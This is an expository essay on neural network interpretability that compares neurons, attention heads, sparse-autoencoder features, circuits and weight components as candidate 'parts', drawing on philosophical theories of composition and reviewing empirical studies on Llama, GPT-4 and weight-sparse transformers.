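# Parts and wholes in neural network interpretability: neurons, features, circuits and weight components

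## What it means for a network to have parts

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose its layout, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs score well on examples. Nobody decides in advance what each step is for, so the research field of interpretability tries to work this out afterwards. Researchers usually divide the network into parts, find out what each part does, and show how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. They disagree about what the parts are. They also work with different ideas of how parts make up a whole, and a method that suits one idea can fail under another.

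### The units of a network

The smallest unit is the weight, or parameter: a number that training fixes and that sets how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. An activation is the value, or the vector (ordered list) of values, that the network computes at some point for a given input. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change with every input. A layer is one stage of the calculation. In the plainest case it multiplies an incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of further weights b, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result:

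h = ReLU(Wx + b)

The nonlinear function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is the layer's activation, h, and a neuron is one coordinate of h. One row of W holds the weights into that neuron, and one column of the next layer's matrix holds the weights out of it.

Without the nonlinear function, two successive layers would combine into a single matrix, W₂W₁. Infinitely many other pairs of matrices have the same product, so the neurons in between would mark no real boundary. ReLU prevents the layers from combining this way, but it also makes a neuron's inputs interact, so the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, whereas ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3.

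Large language models mostly use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Some of the additions come from neurons, which work on each position separately. Others come from attention heads, units that move information from one token position to another. Leaving the other positions aside, two layers f₁ and f₂ change a starting vector r₀ into

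r₂ = r₀ + f₁(r₀) + f₂(r₀ + f₁(r₀))

The result is a sum of three terms, but the last term depends on the one before it. Much of the disagreement about parts is about how much importance to give the addition relative to this dependence.

The full list of a network's weights, with the order of operations, is enough to compute every output. It fails as an explanation because a person can only use it by running the network. A large model has billions of weights, and listing them gives no shorter account of why the network responded as it did or how it would respond to an untried kind of input. A single neuron's arithmetic is simple, but the philosopher Rabiza (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI) that, viewed in isolation, it does not show what the neuron contributes to the network's behaviour. An explanation therefore needs units larger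 than one multiplication and smaller than the whole network.

### Dividing by structure and dividing by function

Researchers can look for such units through structural or functional decomposition, a distinction Rabiza takes from philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience. Structural decomposition divides a system into physical parts with particular sizes, shapes and positions. Functional decomposition divides it by the jobs its parts do and their causal contribution to the whole. Localization then identifies which physical part does which job. Investigators normally begin with a guess at the parts and revise it as they learn more. They may then recompose the parts into a working model to test whether those parts, in that arrangement, produce the behaviour.

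The structural parts of an image-recognition network are its layers, its neurons and its filters, which are small matrices of weights that slide across the picture. A functional decomposition of the same network might split face recognition into the detection of ears, eyes and noses. Whether any single neuron or filter detects eyes is an empirical question, and it may be that none does. These roles form during training, and Rabiza notes that designers often do not foresee them. A neuron can have several roles or share a single role with many others. Superposition, the theory that networks store more features than they have dimensions, is an attempt to explain why.

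The structural parts of a network are positions in its layout, not pieces of matter, because software stores the network as arrays of numbers and different chips can run the same arrays. Some philosophers would hesitate to call these positions parts, but ordinary usage is broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples such as a suffix that is part of a file name and a conclusion that is part of an argument. Kit Fine, the philosopher whose work supplies the tests below, calls restricting parthood to material things "something of a philosopher's myth" (quoted in Righetti 2024, *The Mereology of Concepts*).

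### Four tests for a way of composing

Saying what the parts of a thing are leaves open how they make it up. Mereology, the formal study of parts and wholes, has a standard theory that recognises one way of composing, the sum or fusion: the whole that contains the given things and nothing besides. Fine (2010), in *Towards a Theory of Part*, treats this as one way among several. The most useful piece of his framework for present purposes is a set of four principles, which Cotnoir (2015) sets out in *Abelian Mereology*. Let Σ be any operation that builds a whole out of some things. Then one can ask whether Σ obeys each of these:

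- Collapse: Σ(x) = x. A single part makes just itself.
- Levelling: Σ(Σ(x, y), Σ(u, v)) = Σ(x, y, u, v). Nesting makes no difference.
- Absorption: Σ(x, x, y, y) = Σ(x, y). Repetition makes no difference.
- Permutation: Σ(x, y, z) = Σ(y, z, x), and the same for every other reordering. Order makes no difference.

Cotnoir points out that if words were mereological sums of letter types, "stared" and "starred" would be the same word, because adding an r to something that already contains r adds nothing. "Stared" and "trades" would also be the same word, because the order of the parts makes no difference to a sum. Words therefore obey neither absorption nor permutation, and a theory of words that assumed either principle would treat some different words as the same.

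Westerhoff (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Composition Operations*, had earlier proposed very similar tests. He calls an operation that passes his versions of the first three "plain", "flat" and "diverse". Instead of permutation, he asks whether the same items can compose in more than one way. For example, the same books can form different rows on a shelf but only one set.

The table applies Fine's four tests to two standard cases from philosophy and to the two operations in the residual stream formula. The last column records something the tests leave out.

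| Way of composing | Collapse | Levelling | Absorption | Permutation | Can parts cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mereological sums | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Vector addition | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chains of layers | yes | yes | no | no | yes, where one layer undoes another |

Sets fail collapse, because the set whose only member is a differs from a, and they fail levelling, because a set of two sets differs from the set of all their members. Florio, Linnebo and colleagues derive this profile for sets from their axioms in *Core Constructional Ontology (CCO)*, a project that builds on Fine's ideas to organise industrial data. Mereological sums pass all the tests, but they lose information about how the whole was formed. Great Britain is the fusion of England, Wales and Scotland and also the fusion of its counties, and Westerhoff concludes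 that fusions in general have no unique decomposition.

Vector addition matches neither. It fails absorption, since x + x is 2x and not x (unless x is zero). It also lets parts cancel. Both x + (−x) and y + (−y) are the zero vector, so the result doesn't show which vectors were added. On Fine's definition, as Cotnoir reports it, x is a component of y if composing x with other things gives y. But for any vectors x and y, y equals x + (y − x). Any two different vectors are therefore components, and hence parts, of each other, which Fine's framework rules out. So addition alone does not divide an activation into parts. Anyone who holds that activations are sums of meaningful vectors also has to say which vectors count as parts.

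The operation in the mereological literature closest to vector addition is the one Cotnoir calls merge. It combines multisets, which are like sets except that it matters how many times each member occurs. Merging {a, a, b} with {b, b} gives {a, a, b, b, b}, and the order of the members makes no difference. Unlike vectors, multisets cannot cancel, because no member can occur a negative number of times. If a theory fixes a list of linearly independent directions and allows only positive amounts of each, its sums behave much like merged multisets, and each sum has only one decomposition. Dropping either restriction can make the decomposition ambiguous again. The comparison also supports Cotnoir's worry that the four principles in Fine's framework are not enough to determine a form of composition, since two operations can agree on all four and still differ on something as important as cancellation.

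Reordering a chain of layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before, can also change the result. Suppose one layer adds 1 to the residual stream and another adds a copy of the stream's current value. Starting from 3, the first order gives 4 and then 8, and the reverse order gives 6 and then 7. Repeating a layer usually changes the result too, although applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once. A chain of layers is therefore like a word, in which both the order and the number of the letters matter.

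In additive composition, the whole is the sum of its parts, whatever their arrangement. In structural composition, the whole depends on how the parts are arranged or connected. The psychology of concepts has a similar split, judging from Righetti's survey. Prototype theory represents a concept as a list of attributes, each with a degree of importance, while the "knowledge view" represents it as a network of relations between attributes. For example, a bird's feathers and wings enable it to fly, and flying enables it to nest in trees. Both accounts can use the same attributes, but only the knowledge view treats the connections between them as part of the concept.

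### When a property is only an aggregate

Fine's tests apply to wholes. A second set of tests, from the philosopher of science William Wimsatt, applies to one property of a whole at a time, which is often what an experimenter can measure. The weight of a pile of sand depends only on the weights of the grains, but whether the pile stands up depends on how they lie. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, observes that most scientists call a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised, and he analyses emergence as a failure of the property to be a mere aggregate. Being an aggregate takes four conditions:

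1. The property stays the same when parts change places, or when equivalent parts from elsewhere replace them.
2. Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property and not its kind.
3. The property survives when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together.
4. The parts do not reinforce or inhibit one another in ways that affect the property.

A property can meet these conditions to different degrees, depending on how the system is divided into parts. Wimsatt regards this dependence as useful, because if a property is close to being an aggregate under one division and far from it under another, that is a reason to prefer the first division, at least for that property. He later describes the conditions as a tool of discovery that can help investigators draw good boundaries around objects and their parts. He grants that the conditions may overlap and that the operation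 combining the parts need not be addition; in some cases multiplication may be right.

He also warns that a linear approximation can make a system look additive when it is not, because a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Experiments on neural networks often measure the effect of a small change near one particular input, so they run the same risk.

### A network of two neurons

A very small network is enough to show both sets of tests at work. It has one input x, two neurons and one output y:

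y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

One neuron, P, has input and output weights of 1, and the other, N, has input and output weights of −1. The network returns its input, so y equals x. For x = 3, P has the value 3 and N has the value 0, so y is 3. For x = −2, P has the value 0 and N has the value 2, so y is −2.

If we exchange the two output weights, so that P has −1 and N has 1, the network computes −x instead of x. For x = 3 the output is −3, and for x = −2 it is 2. Both networks contain the same weights, two 1s and two −1s, so we cannot tell them apart from any description of the weights that leaves out their positions, such as their sum or how often each value occurs.

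A theory by the philosopher Karen Bennett, which Cotnoir discusses, fits the case better. In her theory, a whole has slots, each slot has one filler, and the same thing can fill several slots. A network's layout determines its slots, and the numbers that fill them come from training. Two 1s and two −1s can fill the four slots of this network in six ways, which produce four different functions: two of the six networks compute x, two compute −x, one computes −2ReLU(x) and one computes 2ReLU(−x).

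The two networks that compute x differ only in that P and N have swapped places, each keeping both of its weights. This suggests treating each neuron, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, as a part. The output is not an aggregate of the four separate weights, because it fails Wimsatt's first condition when they are the parts. With the neurons as parts, P contributes ReLU(x), N contributes −ReLU(−x), and the output is the sum of these contributions. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output, and a third neuron would add its own contribution without changing the other two. The contributions can be added in any grouping, and neither depends on the other. So for a given input, the output is an aggregate of the neurons.

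That conclusion holds only for the output at a given input. The network's graph is a straight line only because both neurons contribute, in matching proportions. Each neuron's own graph is flat on one side of zero, so removing either neuron puts a bend in the line. The two contributions also stop simply adding together if the output feeds into another ReLU, because what N adds to the final result then depends on what P has supplied, as in the earlier example of 3 and −2.

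The example also supports Wimsatt's warning. An experimenter who tried only positive inputs would find that N is always 0 and that removing it changes nothing, and would naturally conclude that P alone produces the output. On negative inputs, the roles of P and N are reversed. The network's behaviour alone would not show which parts it has either, because a single wire with a weight of 1 also returns its input and has no neurons. Two networks can compute the same function with different parts, so an account of a network's parts has to be based on what happens inside it.

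### Four candidates for the parts

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of part for real networks. The oldest approach is to start with the network's existing units, neurons and attention heads, and try to explain what each one does. A second view is that the meaningful units are features, directions in activation space that each represent one property. On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of a few features, which researchers often find with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of them. A third view is that the parts are circuits, subgraphs of the network's computation that carry out particular tasks, and that the connections in a circuit matter as much as what they connect. The most recent approach is to divide the weights into parameter components, vectors that add up to the network's full weights.

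Features and parameter components both rely on vector addition, which ignores order. It is therefore doubtful whether a sum of features can record relations, such as which colour belongs to which shape in a picture with two of each. A second dispute is about experiments that remove parts one at a time and compare the results, since these tell experimenters about the whole only to the extent that the parts' effects add. A third question is what goes wrong, or unexpectedly right, when people treat a network's weights as a set or a sum, even though swapping two weights can reverse what the network computes. The last dispute is whether a network has one correct decomposition or several that serve different purposes equally well.

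## The case for neurons and attention heads as the parts

A network's architecture defines its neurons and attention heads, so researchers don't need to train a second network to extract them, and any two researchers who study the same model start from the same list. Defenders of these units make two claims. One is that the units are convenient places to intervene, because researchers can switch them off, measure what changes and arrive at an explanation of manageable size. The other is that each unit does one job that a person could describe. A unit can be convenient without having one job, and most of the recent evidence concerns convenience.

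### Why neurons are more than a choice of axes

In a transformer, the neurons are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). In the simplest design, one matrix, W_in, maps the residual stream to the neurons, and a second, W_out, maps their values back to the residual stream. A vector's coordinates depend on the axes we choose, so we need a reason to prefer the axes that the neurons define.

No such reason applies to the residual stream. Suppose we rotate every vector in the stream by a rotation matrix R. If we replace W_in with W_inR⁻¹, each MLP's input is the same as before, and if we replace W_out with RW_out, its output is rotated to match the stream. Once we adjust the attention heads and the network's first and last matrices in the same way, the network's outputs are identical for every input. (Many transformers also divide the stream by its overall size before each layer, but rotation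 doesn't change that size.) The calculation doesn't depend on which axes we use, so a single coordinate of the residual stream has no special status.

The same trick fails inside the MLP. Take two neurons whose inputs are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can reorder the neurons or multiply one by a positive number if we compensate elsewhere, but we can't replace them with mixtures of each other. Researchers call a set of axes like this a privileged basis. It can make training more likely to align properties with neurons, because a property with its own neuron also has its own threshold, but it doesn't guarantee this.

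A similar argument applies to attention heads. Each head calculates its own proportions for mixing information from different tokens by applying a nonlinear function to its own scores, so we cannot blend two heads that use different proportions. But we can rotate the vectors that a head copies, just as we can rotate the residual stream, so the argument supports treating the whole head as a unit, but not its individual coordinates.

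As in the earlier network of two neurons, the neurons' contributions add up to the MLP's output (plus a constant in some models), so setting one neuron to zero removes exactly that neuron's contribution. Setting a part's value to zero or another fixed value is called ablation. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation, so researchers who build circuits from its latents, the entries in its dictionary, have to include an error term that they cannot interpret. They also still have to account for the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* that a latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

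### Units with several jobs

The best early evidence that single units have describable jobs came from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) examined neurons in the network InceptionV1 and found detectors for curves, dog heads and cars. The car detector drew on earlier detectors for windows and wheels, and the weights between them showed where in the picture the windows and wheels should appear. But the same article described a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition.

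Several attention heads can also perform the same function. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Wang and colleagues (2022) found several heads that copied the right name to the end of a sentence. When the researchers ablated those heads, other heads partly compensated. This is one reason some researchers prefer weight components that can span several heads. By the early 2020s, most people who traced circuits in language models either had settled for coarse units, such as whole heads and whole MLPs, or were about to turn to sparse autoencoders.

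### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the field gave up on neurons too early, partly because of an unfair comparison. Earlier work compared sparse autoencoders with the MLP's output, which is in the same space as the residual stream and has no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before W_out mixes them.

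Their main test uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons at each token position. The model has to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers took 300 pairs of sentences, singular and plural, and gave every neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and set all the others to their average values. They then measured two things on 40 new pairs:

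- Faithfulness: how much of the model's preference remains when only the circuit is working. A perfect score is 1.
- Completeness: how much remains when the circuit is ablated and the rest is working. Here a perfect score is 0, because a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that could do the task.

With integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents from Llama Scope, an existing collection of sparse autoencoders. A newer attribution method, RelP, eliminated this difference in size. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the current input, so the attribution needs less compute and is less noisy. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The study does not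 modify the model, so the model loses no capability.

The count of 200 neurons, however, treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The researchers also left the attention heads intact when they ablated neurons, so the 200 neurons do not perform the task alone. A list of neurons gives little information about how the units interact. When Arora and colleagues tested connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

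In a second experiment, the researchers asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

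So a single neuron can have a large and predictable effect on a task, but the study's lists of neurons suggest that this is often not its only effect. In Llama, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the researchers describe the two cases separately. One neuron in the agreement circuit is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Another has one description about words like "there" and "here" and a second about the letter G in the context of train stations. These descriptions come from an automatic method, and some may be wrong. Still, a neuron can belong in a small circuit for verbs and do something unrelated in other text. The agreement test would not reveal this, because all its sentences test agreement.

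### Training a network to have readable units

Another approach is to limit mixing between units during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, eventually leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This also gave the residual stream a privileged basis, since rotating the basis would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

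The team wrote 20 test tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was set to its average value. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that was equally good at predicting code.

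The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. Ablating a circuit's nodes while leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

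Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. It does not expect the method to reach the most capable models. Some nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text, but others do not, and in the more complex tasks a concept often spreads over several nodes that also do other work.

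It is also unclear whether the network really uses these small circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also played a different role without the rest of the network. One was negative on female names in the extracted circuit but positive on male names in the full model.

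Another of his tests used sentences with two names, in which the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first name. During the search the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model got 81% right when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut, but many of the extracted circuits failed almost completely on these same-gender sentences.

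Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He set the removed units to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on his post who works on parameter decomposition suspects a similar problem in the recent work on neurons, but hasn't checked. Researchers who ablate many units at once can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The Transluce study is less prone to this because it ranks neurons by attribution instead of searching for the set with the best score. But its new sentences follow the same patterns as the old ones, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut like the one Drori found.

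### Does one unit do one job?

The most direct test of the one-job claim examines single weights instead of neurons. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time, found the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. To pass, a rule could apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

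The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule, and the percentage that passed reliably on ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison, because they share a design and differ in sparsity. Sparse training raised the share of weights with one describable job about sixfold, but the great majority of the nonzero weights still failed the test. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. Some weights may have failed because their one job is hard to state as a short rule. In a dense model, most single weights also have so little effect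 that there is hardly anything to describe. The results count against the idea that the individual weights of an ordinary network can be understood separately. They do not directly settle whether neurons have one job, because a neuron with a single job could still have many weights that make no sense on their own.

### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

A network trained to have clean parts shows that clean parts are possible, though with a tradeoff. Finding that ordinary networks do the same calculations in a less tidy form would tell us more, and Gao and colleagues have some evidence that they do. One of their sparse models determines how many brackets will close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. The team predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with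 too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The shared mistake is evidence that the models use the same procedure, but a dense model could spread that procedure over many neurons that also do other things.

The team also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called "bridges" to translate between their activations. When they changed a single coordinate that encoded the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The translated change was a direction in the dense model's residual stream, where no single coordinate has a special status, so the dense counterpart of the sparse model's readable unit was not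 a neuron or an attention head.

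## The case for features as parts that add up

Many researchers think that directions like the one that switched the quotation marks are the real parts of an activation. On their view, an activation is the sum of the features for the properties that are present. If a₁ to aₘ are the directions and z₁ to zₘ are the amounts of each property in the current input, the activation is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

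This claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the step from properties to activation is linear. A network may use many nonlinear steps to work out whether a sentence is sarcastic, and the hypothesis covers only how it stores the answer.

As a claim about composition, the hypothesis means that order makes no difference and that each feature contributes the same vector whatever else is present. It usually comes with the assumption that almost all the amounts are zero for any one input, because a piece of text has only a few of the properties it might have. This assumption is called sparsity. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) compare this picture to "a bag of features" with no structure inside it. They also distinguish a weak version of the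 hypothesis, in which networks represent some properties this way, from a strong version that covers all properties. They report that the strong version is false for some models.

The weak version has better support. In early word embeddings (vectors that represent words), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers have since used directions in a model's activations to detect many other properties, and have changed what a model writes by adding a direction to its activations.

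### Storing a feature and reading it back

Detecting a property and changing it are evidence for different claims, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation is the claim above, that the activation is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that we can recover each amount with an inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector we use for this is a probe. If bᵢ is the probe for property i, the reading is

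bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + (the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over every other feature j)

The first term is the one we want, and the rest is interference. Accessibility also matters for the network's own computation, because the next layer starts by taking inner products of this kind.

A probe has to be perpendicular to the other features to avoid interference, but it doesn't have to point the same way as its own feature. Garg and colleagues construct cases where a probe and its feature are almost perpendicular. A feature can therefore be written into the activation along one direction and read out along another.

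### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs to represent far more properties than that. Superposition would get around this limit by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

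Three features are enough to show the arithmetic. Let u, v and w be directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

u = (1, 0), v = (−1/2, √3/2), w = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two different directions is −1/2, and the inner product of each direction with itself is 1. To read the features back, we take the activation's inner product with each direction and apply ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero. The toy networks use the same readout with an added bias.

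| Active features | Activation | Inner products with u, v, w | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| u | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| u and v | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| u, v and w | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the interference. When two features are active, each is recovered at half strength, because interference from the other subtracts 1/2. When all three are active, they add up to zero, so the result is the same as when none are active.

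With two features active, the readings are wrong, but the features can still be recovered. Adding equal amounts of u, v and w changes nothing, so u + v is the same vector as 2u + 2v + w. If amounts can't be negative, u + v is the version with the smallest total, and a procedure that searches for the smallest total will recover both features at full strength. However, that search is not an inner product. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling superposition linear or non-linear according to whether a linear decoder can recover the feature. When all three features are equally active, even the search fails, because they sum to the zero vector and the smallest total that gives zero has no features active.

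In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be linearly independent. Without linear independence, an activation may break down into features in more than one way, and sparsity has to limit the possible decompositions.

This works much better in a large space than in a plane. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.01. If interference is random, 20 other features active at strength 1 produce a total of about 0.04, which a small threshold can remove, while 5,000 produce about 0.7, nearly as large as the signal.

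Garg and colleagues analyze the worst case, in which all the interference adds up instead of partly canceling. If at most k features are active, keeping each inner product below ε/k keeps the total error below ε. Fitting m directions this close to perpendicular takes a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m (for a fixed ε), and they prove that no linear method can do much better. Going from a thousand features to a million therefore only doubles the dimensions needed, but doubling the number active at once quadruples them. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, as a sparse autoencoder does, doesn't help much.

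Superposition is easy to see in toy networks because the experimenter chooses the features, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their toy results would carry over to real networks. Finding neurons that respond to several features doesn't prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, gives the example of two features stored at right angles in two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though there are still no more features than dimensions. The review also notes that testing for superposition in a trained network requires assuming how properties map to activations, and that this assumption is usually the linear representation hypothesis. A test that assumes the hypothesis can't be independent evidence for it.

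### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the directions from a large collection of activations, without anyone naming the properties in advance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the two main designs, which go through the same steps:

1. Take an activation x, such as the residual stream at one token, and subtract a learned offset c.
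2. Multiply the result by an encoder matrix, which has one row for each latent. This takes one inner product per latent.
3. Set most of the results to zero. The older design adds a bias to each and applies ReLU. The newer one keeps the k largest and discards the rest, a rule called TopK. What remains is a list of amounts, z.
4. Multiply each latent's amount by its decoder direction, add up the results and put the offset back: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c.
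5. Compare x̂ with x. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between them. The ReLU design adds a sparsity penalty, λ(z₁ + … + zₙ), where λ sets how much sparsity matters. TopK needs no penalty.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss over a very large number of activations. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every amount towards zero, including those that should be large. TopK avoids this.

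The fourth step assumes that activations are additive. A decoder that can only add directions will describe any set of activations as sums of directions, whether or not the network built them that way. A small reconstruction error doesn't test the assumption, because a big enough dictionary can approximate anything. In the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, because it could have a latent for every possible vector. The second and third steps also assume that an inner product and a cut-off are enough to detect each feature. Garg and colleagues' result implies that a network could store features as a sum and still have too many active at once for an SAE to read them accurately.

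An SAE's results can support three claims. The first is that the sum reconstructs the vector, so x̂ is close to x. The second is that the sum preserves behaviour, so the network's output hardly changes when x̂ replaces x. The third and most ambitious is that the network uses these summands, meaning that later layers respond to the amounts of these particular latents. A small reconstruction error can still damage behaviour if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on, so the first claim doesn't guarantee the second. Preserving behaviour also can't show which summands the network uses, because any two lists that add up to the same x̂ have exactly the same effect on behaviour.

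### Reconstruction and the remainder

The early results were about readability and scale. In 2023, two separate groups, one of them Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained SAEs on small transformers and found latents for such things as DNA sequences and legal terminology. The next year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with a dictionary of 34 million latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that only 12 million of these were ever active. Their own SAE had 16 million latents, of which 7% were inactive. They trained it on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

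Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, but the trend fitted the data much better when the researchers included some error that no dictionary size would remove. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. Later work by Engels and colleagues, summarised by Sharkey and colleagues, suggests that at least part of the remaining error is structured. A linear formula can predict much of the error's size and direction from the original activation, which wouldn't work if the error were pure noise. SAEs may therefore systematically miss some kinds of content.

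In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right directions. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding up random directions from a list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. The hypothesis was true of this data by design, and they gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and correct sparsity.

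In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations (100% would be perfect reconstruction). Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but one of the other designs recovered just 3 of the 3,200 features despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance.

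This test is hard because random directions in 100 dimensions have inner products of about 0.1 in size, so the 19 other active features produce interference of about 0.4 against a signal of about 1. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be found. The other designs achieved similar reconstruction with the wrong directions.

### What happens when the sum replaces the activation

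When Gao and colleagues substituted their SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older measure.

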